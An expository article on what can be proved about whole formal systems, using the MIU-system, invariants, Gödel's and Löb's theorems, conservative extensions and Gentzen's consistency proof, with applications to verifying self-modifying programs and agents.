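# Proving Properties of a Whole Formal System That Is Incomplete or Modifies Itself

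## Formal systems, programs and what it means to prove something about them

A formal system consists of a language, a set of axioms and a set of inference rules, which together determine which statements are theorems. Early in the twentieth century, logicians began to study such systems as mathematical objects, asking whether a system ever yields a contradiction and whether it can prove or disprove every statement in its language. Computer scientists later asked similar questions about programs, and some AI safety researchers now ask them about agents that rewrite their own code. A proof about a whole system covers everything the system can ever derive or do. Such proofs are harder to find than proofs of single theorems, and a change to the rules can invalidate them.

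### A system small enough to see whole

The MIU-system, a puzzle of Douglas Hofstadter's that the lecture notes *Formal systems* restate in exact form, has an alphabet of three letters and a single axiom, the string MI. Four rules turn old strings into new ones:

- If a string ends in I, add U at the end.
- Double whatever follows the first M.
- Replace III, anywhere in the string, by U.
- Delete UU, anywhere in the string.

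A derivation is a finite list of strings in which each line is an axiom or comes from earlier lines by a rule. For example, the list MI, MII, MIIII, MUI is a derivation that starts with the axiom MI, doubles the I's twice, and then replaces three I's with a U. Its last line, MUI, is therefore a theorem. *The MU-puzzle* (Hofstadter, 1994) uses "theorem" in this technical sense, to mean a string that the rules can produce. The word does not imply that the string is true or important.

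The claim that every theorem of the MIU-system starts with M is a metatheorem, a proved statement *about* a formal system. It can't be derived inside the system, because the system's language contains only strings of M, I and U. To prove it, we show that the axiom starts with M and that each of the four rules turns a string that starts with M into another string that starts with M. Every theorem must then start with M. Starting with M is an invariant, a property that the axioms have and every rule preserves.

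This metatheorem shows at once that IU is not a theorem, which deriving theorems cannot do. Someone who listed all derivations in order of length, looking for one that ends in IU, would never find one and never run out of derivations to check, so the search would never give an answer.

### Consistent, sound, incomplete, decidable

Unlike MIU strings, the strings of the pq-system, also in *Formal systems*, have a meaning. The system's axiom is `-p-q--`. One rule adds a dash to each of the first and last groups, and the other adds a dash to each of the middle and last groups. If we read p as "plus", q as "equals" and each group of dashes as a number, the axiom means 1 + 1 = 2.

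A system is sound if all its theorems are true under the intended reading. The pq-system is sound, since the axiom is true and each rule adds one to both sides of an equation. It also derives every true sum of two positive whole numbers. If we keep the same rules but read q as "is at least", all the theorems remain true, so the system is still sound. But the string `-p-q-` ("one plus one is at least one") is now true and cannot be derived.

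Most systems of interest have a sign for "not", and for these logicians define two further properties without mentioning truth. A system is consistent if it never derives both a statement and its negation. It is incomplete if, for some statement A in its language, it derives neither A nor not-A. For a sound system, being incomplete means failing to derive a true statement, because either A or not-A is true.

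Soundness implies consistency, since A and not-A cannot both be true. But a consistent system can be unsound. For example, a system whose only axiom is "1 + 1 = 3", with no rule that leads to its denial, is consistent even though its axiom is false. (Usage varies, and *Formal systems* treats "sound" and "consistent" as synonyms.) Completeness is not a virtue by itself either, because an inconsistent system proves every statement and so is trivially complete, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* points out.

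A question is decidable if one mechanical procedure always stops and gives the right answer, yes or no, in every instance. Listing all derivations does not decide whether a string is a theorem, because the search stops with "yes" when the string is a theorem but may run forever when it is not. Logicians call a question with such a procedure semi-decidable.

Sometimes it is also easy to confirm that a string is not a theorem. Without the two MIU rules that shorten strings, every step makes a string longer, so to test a ten-letter string it is enough to check derivations of at most ten lines. In a complete and consistent system, one can search for a proof of A and a proof of not-A side by side. The search must eventually find one of them, and a proof of not-A shows that A is not a theorem, so every such system is decidable. A decidable system can still leave truths unproved. Counting dashes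 settles whether a string is a theorem of the pq-system, but under the "at least" reading infinitely many true statements are not theorems.

### Peano arithmetic and the box

The standard example of a serious formal system is Peano arithmetic, a theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It starts from seven basic axioms about zero, the successor of a number (the next one, written x′), addition and multiplication. To these it adds the induction schema:

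φ(0) ∧ ∀x[φ(x) → φ(x′)] → ∀x φ(x)

In words, if 0 has the property φ, and x′ has it whenever x does, then every number has it. The schema gives one axiom for each formula φ, so Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms. It is still a formal system, because a machine can check whether a given sentence is an instance of the schema, which is all the definition requires.

Peano arithmetic is sound, meaning that everything it proves about numbers is true, and it is therefore consistent. It is also incomplete, by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, and no procedure decides which statements are its theorems. Incompleteness does not invalidate the theorems that a system has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists some interesting theories that are complete and decidable. Presburger showed in 1929 that arithmetic with addition and no multiplication is one, and Tarski showed in 1948 that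 the elementary theory of the real numbers, with both addition and multiplication, is another.

The formulas of Peano arithmetic are about numbers, but Gödel assigned every formula a number as its code. Checking a proof is mechanical, so arithmetic can express the relation "p is the code of a correct proof of the formula with code x". Adding "there is a p such that" in front turns this relation into a provability predicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives the usual shorthand, in which □A means "Peano arithmetic proves A".

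Logicians write PA ⊢ A to state, from outside the system, that Peano arithmetic proves A. The formula □A expresses this in the system's own language, and the system may or may not prove that formula. With ⊥ for a contradiction, ¬□⊥ expresses the consistency of Peano arithmetic, which Peano arithmetic does not prove, by Gödel's second theorem. The formula □A → A ("if A is provable, then A") is true for every A, but by Löb's theorem Peano arithmetic proves it only when it already proves A.

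### Programs and agents as formal systems

The link between logic and computing goes back to the definition of a formal system. Sieg (2020), in *Gödel’s Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, recounts how Gödel came to believe that only Turing's analysis of mechanical procedure had made the general notion of a formal system precise. A machine must be able to apply the inference rules without understanding anything, and Turing had defined such a machine. Conversely, the logician Emil Post defined Turing machines as production systems, which are sets of rules for rewriting strings, much like the four MIU rules.

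Rewriting logic builds on this similarity. It is a simple logic that, according to Meseguer's *Twenty Years of Rewriting Logic*, can express both concurrent computation and logical deduction. The manual for Maude, a programming language based on rewriting logic, explains that a program's states correspond to propositions and the transitions between states correspond to steps of deduction.

For example, a program with one variable might start with x = 0 and repeatedly add 2. The starting state is the axiom, the instruction "add 2" is the rule, a run of the program is a derivation, and the states that the program can reach are the theorems. "x is always even" is a metatheorem, and its proof has the same form as the one about the letter M. Zero is even, and adding 2 to an even number gives another even number.

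An agent acts on its surroundings and reacts to them, so the state must also include those surroundings, and some of the rules must describe how the world responds to the agent. Those rules are a model of the world, and a proof that relies on them may not hold in practice if the model is wrong.

An agent can also resemble a formal system by containing a theory, such as Peano arithmetic with some axioms about the agent's situation, and choosing its actions by what it can prove. Gödel's and Löb's theorems then apply directly to the agent's reasoning, whereas they do not apply in that way to a program that only moves from state to state.

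A trained neural network such as a large language model is a program only in the limited sense that a computer multiplies and adds billions of learned numbers and uses the result to pick the next piece of text. It is not a theory, because nobody wrote axioms for it and its outputs do not follow from one another by rules of inference. If it affirms a claim in one conversation and denies it in the next, that does not make it able to derive every statement, as a contradiction would in a theory. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI*, an informal research note, concludes that the "consistency" of such a model is not formally well defined and that Gödel's results do not apply to it directly. The note carries little authority, but it seems right on this point.

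The main thing a prover lacks is an invariant that can be read from a network's table of weights as easily as anyone can see that "add 2" keeps x even. According to the same note, proofs about networks are confined to restricted architectures and narrow properties, such as local robustness, which means that small changes to an input leave the output the same.

### What a proof is measured against, and what it rests on

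A program can be correct only relative to a specification, which is a formal statement of what it should do. Specifications are easy to get wrong even for small tasks. For example, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the specification "the output is in ascending order", so a specification for sorting must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. That correction takes one line, but nobody knows how many corrections "the agent does no harm" would need.

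Every proof about a real machine also has a trusted base, which is everything the proof assumes correct without proving it. The developers of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to the hardware), publish theirs in *What the Proofs Assume*. It lists about 340 lines of assembly code in the version for ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, the hardware itself, and the correct behaviour of any device that can write to memory directly. The proofs also assume that the axioms of the underlying logic are consistent and that the proof checker checked them correctly. The developers consider both of these assumptions very unlikely to fail.

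People can shrink a trusted base. On some processors, an automatic tool verifies the compiler's output for seL4, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. The base can never be empty, because some assumption about the physical world always remains. For example, a cosmic ray can flip a bit in a correct kernel.

The assumptions behind a proof are not always true. The proof that seL4 keeps secrets confidential assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could leak, but the developers state that the model omits some, such as timing channels. The theorem holds only for the channels in the model.

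### Three senses of "tractable"

People who call the proof of some property tractable, or hopeless, may mean any of three things.

People who say that a statement can be proved may mean only that a proof exists. Whether one exists depends on the system. A statement that one system cannot prove is trivially provable in another that has it as an axiom, so calling a statement "unprovable" conveys very little unless one names the system. The hard part is finding a stronger system that one has reason to believe.

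Proving something about programs may mean having a general procedure that decides every question of a given type. Rice's theorem rules out such a procedure for every non-trivial property of what programs compute. Proofs about particular programs are still possible. For example, a two-line proof shows that a program that adds 2 to an even number returns an even number.

Or they may mean that the answer can be found with a practical amount of time and memory. Complexity theorists usually count a problem as tractable in this sense if some procedure solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. Many decidable problems fail that test, some by an enormous margin. In *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem*, Stockmeyer and Meyer studied WS1S, a logical language for sentences about whole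 numbers and finite sets of them. Büchi and Elgot had shown by 1960–61 that a procedure can decide whether any such sentence is true. Stockmeyer and Meyer proved that a circuit that does so for all sentences of up to 610 symbols must contain more than 10¹²⁵ gates. They estimated that the known universe could not hold that many protons, even tightly packed. The bound applies to a circuit that must be right about every sentence up to that length, and many individual sentences are easy to decide.

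Neural networks show why it is useful to distinguish the senses. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* attributes the difficulty of verifying general networks to the halting problem, the fact that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. This explanation seems wrong for a network of fixed size that runs for a fixed number of steps on inputs of limited length. Such a network has finitely many possible inputs, so if a machine can check the desired property on any one of them, it can in principle check them all, and the question is decidable. As Stockmeyer and Meyer remark, a big enough table of answers decides any finite problem. The obstacle to verifying the network is the size of that table.

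### The question in two parts

Whether anyone can prove what a whole system will do involves two questions, one about incompleteness and one about modification. The first concerns a system whose rules are fixed but leave some statements of its own language undecided. Which properties of the whole system can someone still prove, in which theory, and what does the proof require? The MIU-system and the program that adds 2 show that a proof sometimes takes only a few lines. Proofs are harder for a system strong enough to contain arithmetic, especially when the system has to prove the property about itself.

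The second question concerns systems whose rules can change. *Formal systems* adds a fifth rule to the MIU-system, which lets us derive MUxy from two theorems MUx and MUy. Every theorem still starts with M, but the old proof no longer shows this because it covers only the original four rules. Adding a case for the fifth rule fixes the proof. If the new rule instead deleted the first letter of a string, the property would be false and no proof of it could be repaired. In both examples, a person changes the rules and can examine the change beforehand. Self-modification is a change that a system makes to its own rules, code or parameters, or to those of its successor. A proof meant to hold after self-modification has to cover rules that nobody has written yet.

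## Why checking theorems does not establish how a system behaves

A proof checker is a program that tests whether a derivation follows the rules. If a checker for the MIU-system accepts a derivation of MUI, then MUI is a theorem, but we have learned nothing about strings that do not appear in that derivation. The claim that the system never produces MU is about the whole system. A single derivation of MU would refute it, but no number of checked theorems can establish it.

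Checking theorems is enough if the system is sound, because every theorem that passes is then true. But soundness is itself a metatheorem that someone has to prove for all the rules at once, since a checker works equally well for rules that lead to falsehoods.

### The first three rounds

Hofstadter's puzzle asks whether MU is a theorem. An obvious way to start is to apply every rule in every possible way to MI, then to the results, and so on. OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences, has an entry for these strings with digits in place of letters. OEIS's *Irregular triangle read by rows* gives the following for the first three rounds:

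| Round | Strings |
|---|---|
| 0 | MI |
| 1 | MIU, MII |
| 2 | MIUIU, MIIU, MIIII |
| 3 | MIUIUIUIU, MIIUIIU, MIIIIU, MIIIIIIII, MUI, and MIU again |

These are eleven different theorems, and MU is not among them. Every theorem up to round 2 has I as its second letter. If this were true of all theorems, MU could not be one, but round 3 produces MUI, whose second letter is U.

A longer list has the same weakness. According to OEIS's *Number of theorems in the MIU formal system which can be proved*, eleven rounds produce 106,053,474 different theorems. MU is not one of them, but the list does not show whether it appears in round twelve. Two of the rules shorten strings, so a short theorem may have a long derivation that passes through much longer strings. For example, *MATH 3TP3 Assignment #1 Solutions* derives the four-letter string MIUI in seven steps, one of which produces a ten-letter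 string. So although MU is short, its length gives no obvious point at which to stop searching.

### Counting the I's

MU contains no I's, and 0 is divisible by 3, so showing that the number of I's in a theorem is never divisible by 3 proves that MU is not a theorem. In the table, x and y stand for any strings, and n is the number of I's before the rule applies.

| Axiom or rule | Number of I's afterwards | Why 3 does not divide it |
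|---|---|---|
| MI | 1 | 1 is not a multiple of 3 |
| xI → xIU | n | nothing changes |
| Mx → Mxx | 2n | a remainder of 1 becomes 2, and a remainder of 2 becomes 1 |
| xIIIy → xUy | n − 3 | the remainder stays the same |
| xUUy → xy | n | nothing changes |

The property is therefore an invariant, and MU is not a theorem. These five checks cover derivations of every length, including those from round twelve on.

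In a proof by invariant, finding the invariant is harder than checking it, which is easy. The property "is not MU" holds for every theorem, but the rules do not preserve it, because deleting UU turns MUUU into MU. The proof needs a stronger property that also excludes strings such as MUUU.

In this case the count of I's settles much more than the original puzzle. The assignment's solutions prove that any string made of one M followed by I's and U's is a theorem, provided that the number of I's is not a multiple of 3. The proof is a recipe for deriving the string:

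- Keep doubling MI, which gives M followed by 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on I's. Divided by 3, these numbers leave remainders of 1 and 2 in turn, so there is always a large enough one with the right remainder.
- To remove three I's from the end, add a U, replace the last III by U and delete the resulting UU.
- For each U wanted in the final string, keep three extra I's in its place and replace them by U at the end.

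The derivation of MIUI, for example, goes up to eight I's, removes three, and turns the middle three of the remaining five into a U. Anyone can therefore decide whether a string is a theorem by checking its M's and counting its I's, without deriving it.

Lean, a proof assistant that checks proofs people write in it, has also checked this result. The Lean community's *An MIU Decision Procedure in Lean* defines "derivable" by five clauses, one for the axiom and one for each rule, so a proof about all derivable strings can treat each clause as a separate case. *Decision procedure*, also by the Lean community, uses this method to prove that the number of I's is never a multiple of 3, and concludes that MU is not derivable. The community proves the converse in a companion file.

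The checked theorem does establish how the whole MIU-system behaves, because it is a theorem about that system, proved in another system, Lean. It does not establish what else Lean can prove. The argument against relying on checked theorems therefore applies to theorems derived inside the system whose behaviour is in question, and does not rule out proofs about whole systems.

Such proofs can still be very hard, even for small systems. The Collatz conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The assignment's solutions include a five-rule system intended to derive every string of C's if and only if the conjecture is true. The rules write down n C's and n I's, apply the Collatz steps to the I's, and delete the I when only one is left.

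As printed, however, the rules allow more than that. The halving rule is xCyy → xCy, and its y can stand for C's as well as I's, so the rule also turns CCCC into CCC. The number 4 reaches 1 by halving, so CCCC is a theorem, and CCC follows without any calculation on 3. Any string of C's can be derived this way from a longer one whose length is a power of 2, so the system derives them all even if the conjecture is false. Checking the intended derivations would not reveal this, because they are all correct. Writing yI for y in the halving and tripling rules repairs the system. Whether the repaired system derives every string of C's is then exactly the Collatz problem.

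### What a new rule costs

Suppose someone adds the rule xIIy → xUy to the MIU-system. MU is now a theorem, with the derivation MI, MII, MU. The invariant fails because the new rule removes two I's, which leaves MII with none. Rechecking the 106,053,474 old theorems would not reveal the problem, because adding a rule never invalidates an earlier derivation.

Now suppose the new rule only deletes a U, as in xUy → xy. This leaves the number of I's unchanged, so the invariant still holds. Confirming this takes only one new check, because the axiom and the original rules have not changed and their five checks remain valid. The new rule adds no theorems, since every string it can produce from a theorem has a permitted number of I's and is already derivable.

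Removing a rule does not require rechecking the invariant, because the remaining rules cannot derive any new strings. But it can destroy other properties. Without the doubling rule, for example, the only theorems are MI and MIU, so some strings with a permitted number of I's can no longer be derived.

The same change to a system can preserve one property and break another. With the rule that derives MUxy from MUx and MUy, every theorem still starts with M, but the number of I's can now be a multiple of 3. This is because the rule adds the I's of two strings together, and two numbers that are not multiples of 3 can have a sum that is. The assignment's solutions use this to derive MU. From MIIII they get MUI, and from M with eight I's they get MUIIIII. The new rule joins these into MUIIIIII, which has six I's. Replacing III twice gives MUUU, and deleting UU gives MU.

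With an invariant, verifying a modified system takes one check for each new or changed rule, however many theorems the system has. A gate, meaning a procedure that accepts or rejects proposed modifications, could do these checks automatically. For rules that replace one fixed block of letters with another, the gate can count the I's in both blocks and accept the rule if the difference is a multiple of 3. This gate is sound, because it never accepts a rule that breaks the invariant. It is also conservative, because it rejects some harmless rules, such as xMMy → xIy, which could never apply because no theorem contains two M's. If every new rule has to pass this gate, MU remains underivable however many rules people add.

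This guarantee fails if a modification can change the gate. Suppose a modification replaces the gate with one that accepts everything. No rule about strings has changed, so counting I's reveals no problem, but the next modification can add xIIy → xUy. The guarantee also fails if a modification allows rules to be added without passing through the gate.

To prevent this, we can treat the list of rules and the gate as part of the system's state and strengthen the invariant to require that every current rule preserves the count, that the gate accepts only rules that do, and that no rule enters by another route. If nobody can alter the gate or the route, the last two conditions need to be proved only once. Otherwise each replacement needs its own proof that the new gate is sound. That proof must cover every rule the new gate might ever accept, so counting the I's in two blocks of letters is not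 enough.

### Harmless changes that clash

It may seem enough to check that each change, by itself, leaves MU underivable. But two changes can pass this test separately and fail it together. Add a new letter E to the alphabet, and consider two new rules:

- Replace any I by E.
- Delete any E.

Adding only the replacement rule leaves MU underivable, because an E never disappears once it is in a string. Adding only the deletion rule changes nothing, because no E ever appears. With both rules, MU can be derived from MI. MI becomes MIU, the replacement rule turns MIU into MEU, and the deletion rule turns MEU into MU.

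Checking each rule against the invariant avoids this problem. The replacement rule fails because it turns MI into ME, which has no I's. The gate would thus reject a rule that does no harm by itself, but the rules it accepts can be combined safely, because if every rule preserves the same invariant, any collection of them does too.

A similar clash arises in arithmetic, where the property is consistency. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser improved Gödel's first theorem by constructing a sentence R that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, neither proves nor refutes. Peano arithmetic proves that R is equivalent to the claim that for every proof of R, there is a proof of not-R with a smaller code number.

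Adding R to Peano arithmetic as an axiom would lead to a contradiction only if Peano arithmetic already proved not-R, and adding not-R would do so only if it already proved R. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it proves neither, so each addition is consistent on its own. But a theory with both axioms is inconsistent, so two reviewers who each compared one proposal with the original theory could both approve, and the combined result would be worthless. The same problem arises for any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a machine can construct an undecided sentence from the system's description.

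Reviewing changes one at a time, each against the system as it then stands, prevents the contradiction, because once R is an axiom the reviewer has to reject not-R. But a reviewer who tests only for consistency would accept whichever arrives first, even if it is false. *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences* (2020) proves that a Rosser sentence of this form is true whenever the theory is consistent. If R were false, some number would be a counterexample, and Peano arithmetic could confirm it by a finite calculation and would therefore prove not-R. So if not-R arrives first, the reviewer accepts a false sentence and must then reject R, which is true, and the enlarged theory is consistent but unsound.

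True axioms do not have this problem, because any collection of them is consistent. A gate that accepted only true axioms could safely approve each one separately. But no mechanical gate can accept exactly the true statements of arithmetic, so in practice someone has to give a reason for believing each new axiom.

Even the consistency of a theory with one added sentence may not follow from the consistency of the original theory. *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength* (2022) constructs a sentence η such that neither Peano arithmetic with η nor Peano arithmetic with not-η is equiconsistent with Peano arithmetic alone. That is, Peano arithmetic cannot prove that, if it is consistent, it remains consistent when η is added, and it cannot prove this for not-η either. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, at least one of the two extensions is too,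 but a reviewer cannot tell from this which one to accept.

### Extensions that cannot introduce a contradiction

A conservative extension of a consistent theory is also consistent, whatever the original theory leaves undecided. Such an extension adds new symbols, and axioms about them, but proves nothing new in the old language. ("Conservative" here is unrelated to its use for a gate that rejects good changes.) If the extension were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. That statement belongs to the old language, so the old theory would already prove it and be inconsistent too.

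Definitions are the usual example. We can add a symbol E(x) to Peano arithmetic, for "x is even", with the axiom that E(x) holds exactly when y + y = x for some y. We can turn any proof that uses E(x) into a proof in the old language by replacing the symbol with what it abbreviates. The definition therefore lets us prove nothing new about numbers, although it may make proofs shorter and easier to read.

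An axiom that looks like a definition can make a theory inconsistent. Suppose we add to Peano arithmetic a symbol h(x) for half of x, with the axiom h(x) + h(x) = x for every number x. Then h(1) + h(1) = 1, but Peano arithmetic proves that no number added to itself gives 1, so the new theory is inconsistent. We have to prove that an object exists before we name it. Circular definitions can also cause contradictions, and the proof assistant Isabelle once accepted some that did.

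Two conservative extensions of the same consistent theory cannot contradict each other if they share no new symbols. This follows from a theorem by Abraham Robinson about theories in first-order logic, the standard logic in which Peano arithmetic is written. If two consistent first-order theories contradict each other, then one proves and the other refutes some statement in their shared language. If both are conservative extensions of one theory and share no new symbols, that statement is in the original theory's language. The original theory would then prove both the statement and its negation, so it would be inconsistent.

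Two conservative extensions can contradict each other if they add the same symbol. For example, one person might add a constant c with the axiom c = 0, and another might add c with the axiom c = 1. Each extension is conservative, but together they prove 0 = 1. Renaming one of the constants to d would remove the contradiction.

Adding R or not-R to Peano arithmetic is not a conservative extension, because each resulting system proves a statement in the original language that Peano arithmetic does not. Robinson's theorem therefore does not rule out the contradiction between the two systems. Conservative extensions are safe, but a system that allows no other changes to its axioms will never settle a question in its original language that it could not settle at the start.

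## What incompleteness allows and forbids when the system is the subject of the proof

Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove its own consistency. Two theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 explain why, but they still allow a theory to prove a good deal about itself.

### The first theorem

Gödel's first theorem shows that every consistent formal system containing Robinson arithmetic (Peano arithmetic without the induction schema) is incomplete. The theorem also covers set theory and other systems that are not about numbers, as long as Robinson arithmetic can be translated into them.

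If we take all the true statements of arithmetic as axioms, the theory is consistent and complete, but no machine can recognise its axioms, so it is not a formal system and the incompleteness theorem doesn't apply to it. Adding an undecided statement to a formal system as an axiom doesn't make it complete, because the enlarged system, if consistent, has an undecided statement of its own.

The proof uses the diagonal lemma. For any formula A(x), there is a sentence D such that the system proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝), where ⌜D⌝ is the code number of D. To construct D, let sub(n) be the code of the sentence we get by putting the number n in place of the variable in the formula with code n. Computing sub(n) is mechanical, so arithmetic can express it. Let b be the code of the formula A(sub(x)), and let D be the sentence A(sub(b)). By definition, sub(b) is the code of the sentence we get by putting b into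 the formula with code b, and that sentence is D.

Applying the lemma to the formula "x is not provable" gives a sentence G for which the system proves G ↔ ¬□G, where □ means "provable in the system". Suppose the system proved G. It would then also prove □G, because checking a proof is a finite calculation that the system can carry out. But it would also prove ¬□G, which follows from G and the equivalence. A consistent system therefore does not prove G.

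Suppose instead that the system proved not-G. It would then prove □G, which means that some number is the code of a proof of G. No number is, and the system can prove this for each number separately. A consistent system can prove that such a number exists while also ruling out 0, 1, 2 and so on, so Gödel needed a stronger hypothesis to show that not-G is unprovable. 1-consistency is enough, which means roughly that the system proves no false statement of the form "there is a number that passes this mechanical check". Rosser's sentence R, from the previous section, needs only consistency.

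If the system is consistent, it does not prove G, and since G is equivalent to its own unprovability in the system, G is true. Anyone who knows that the system is consistent therefore knows something the system cannot prove.

### Löb's theorem and the second theorem

The second theorem needs more than a formula that is true of the right code numbers. Its usual proof relies on three derivability conditions, which Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, writes out:

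- D1: if PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A.
- D2: PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3: PA ⊢ □A → □□A.

D1 holds because Peano arithmetic can prove of any actual proof that it is a proof. D2 holds because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A gives a proof of B, and Peano arithmetic can prove this. D3 is D1 proved inside Peano arithmetic.

Löb's theorem (1955) states that if PA ⊢ □A → A, then PA ⊢ A. To derive it, we assume that PA ⊢ □A → A and use the diagonal lemma to get a sentence L for which PA ⊢ L ↔ (□L → A). PA then proves each line of the following table.

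| Step | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → A) | the choice of L |
| 2 | □L → □(□L → A) | D1 applied to step 1, then D2 |
| 3 | □L → (□□L → □A) | step 2 and D2 |
| 4 | □L → □□L | D3 |
| 5 | □L → □A | steps 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □L → A | step 5 and the assumption |
| 7 | L | step 6 and the choice of L |
| 8 | □L | D1 applied to step 7 |
| 9 | A | steps 6 and 8 |

Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which A is the contradiction ⊥. The formula □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which expresses consistency. If Peano arithmetic proved this formula, then by Löb's theorem it would prove ⊥ and be inconsistent. The same argument works for any formal system with enough induction to prove the three conditions. Robinson arithmetic is too weak for this standard proof.

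(Robert Jeroslow showed that the second theorem needs only two of the conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the one he dropped is the one about joining proofs, D2 above, while Grobner names D3. The encyclopedia numbers the two the other way round, which may explain the difference, and its version seems to be the correct one.)

The conditions rule out trivial ways around the theorem. Grobner gives the example of redefining "provable" as "provable, and not the statement 0 = 1". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the new definition covers exactly the same statements as the usual one, and Peano arithmetic easily proves that 0 = 1 is not "provable" in the new sense. But the proof would also work if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, so it gives no reason to think the system is consistent.

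By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove "if A is provable, then A" for any statement A that it does not prove, not only for ⊥. This causes trouble for an agent that has to trust a successor reasoning in the same theory. But the restriction applies only when all we know is that some proof exists. For any particular number n, Peano arithmetic proves "if n is the code of a proof of A, then A". If n is such a code, Peano arithmetic proves A. If it is not, Peano arithmetic can prove that by calculation, and the statement follows trivially. A reasoner in Peano arithmetic can therefore rely on any proof it actually has.

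Even if a system could prove its own consistency, the proof would not reassure a doubter, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency. A consistent system can also falsely prove that it is inconsistent. For example, Peano arithmetic does not prove ¬□⊥, so adding □⊥ as an axiom gives a consistent theory that proves its own inconsistency. A consistency proof is informative only if it comes from assumptions that we have separate reason to trust.

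### An invariant that arithmetic cannot express

An obvious argument that Peano arithmetic is consistent has the same form as the argument about MU, with truth as the invariant. The axioms are true, the rules preserve truth, and 0 = 1 is false.

Peano arithmetic cannot carry out this argument because, by Tarski's theorem, no formula in its language defines truth. If True(x) were such a formula, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence L equivalent to ¬True(⌜L⌝), so L would be true exactly when it was not. Set theory can define truth for statements about numbers, so it proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But set theory assumes far more than Peano arithmetic, so a person who doubts arithmetic has little reason to accept the proof.

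Arithmetic can define truth for formulas up to a fixed complexity, measured by how deeply "for all" and "there is" alternate. Each level has its own partial truth predicate, and no single predicate covers all levels. Using these predicates, Peano arithmetic proves the consistency of each finite set of its own axioms, a result that logicians credit to Andrzej Mostowski. Any single derivation uses only finitely many axioms, so Peano arithmetic comes close to proving its own consistency outright, which the second theorem forbids.

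### Gentzen's proof

In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent by using induction along the ordinals, which continue the sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on with ω, ω + 1, ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. His induction goes up to ε0, the first ordinal after all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Every ordinal below ε0 has a finite notation made of sums and powers of ω, and a machine can tell which of two notations stands for the larger ordinal. Induction up to ε0 amounts to the claim that no sequence of these ordinals can decrease forever.

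In 1944 Reuben Goodstein described a number game that shows what the claim involves. Write a number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. Replace every 2 by 3 and subtract 1. Then replace every 3 by 4 and subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 4, the game goes as follows.

| Number | Written in the current base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
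| 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

The numbers grow, but the ordinals in the last column keep falling, so the game must eventually reach 0, and a program that plays it halts on every input. Starting from 4, reaching 0 takes more than 10^120,000,000 steps. Kirby and Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic does not prove that every such game ends. Gadsby (2025) points out in *Properties of Selector Proofs* that Peano arithmetic does prove this for each starting number separately.

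Gentzen treated derivations in the same way. He assigned each one an ordinal below ε0 and gave a mechanical procedure that turns any derivation of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. If such a derivation existed, repeating the procedure would produce ordinals that decrease forever. Induction up to ε0 rules this out, so no contradiction can be derived.

Apart from that induction, the proof uses only very elementary arithmetic, and it needs the induction only for properties that a machine can check. Peano arithmetic can prove induction up to any particular ordinal below ε0, but not up to ε0 itself, because it could then prove its own consistency.

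Whether Gentzen's proof adds confidence depends on what one doubted. It does without induction for formulas that quantify over all numbers several times, so its assumptions are not simply stronger than Peano arithmetic. Someone who distrusts those formulas can rely instead on a claim about finite notations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even constructivists, who reject much of set theory, can accept limited inductions of this kind. But most people who accept Peano arithmetic do so because its axioms seem obviously true, and for them the simple argument from truth was already enough. Checking Gentzen's proof by machine would catch errors in the reasoning but would not make the assumption about ε0 any more certain.

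### Adding consistency as an axiom

Let Con(T) be the formula expressing that a theory T is consistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, its consistency formula is true, so one might add it as an axiom. Let PA₀ be Peano arithmetic, PA₁ be PA₀ with Con(PA₀), PA₂ be PA₁ with Con(PA₁), and so on. Each theory proves the consistency of the one before it, but not its own. Combining them all gives a theory PA_ω, to which we can add Con(PA_ω) and continue.

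This is about the simplest way a theory can modify itself, and every step is safe if Peano arithmetic is sound. But at every step, the reason for accepting the new axiom has to come from outside the current theory.

Alan Turing studied such progressions in 1939 and found an apparent way around incompleteness. He proved that for any true statement of the form "every number passes this mechanical check", some progression proves it one step after stage ω. In 1962 Solomon Feferman added stronger axioms, called reflection principles, which assert for each formula that if it is provable of a number, it is true of that number. With these axioms, every true statement of arithmetic is provable at some stage.

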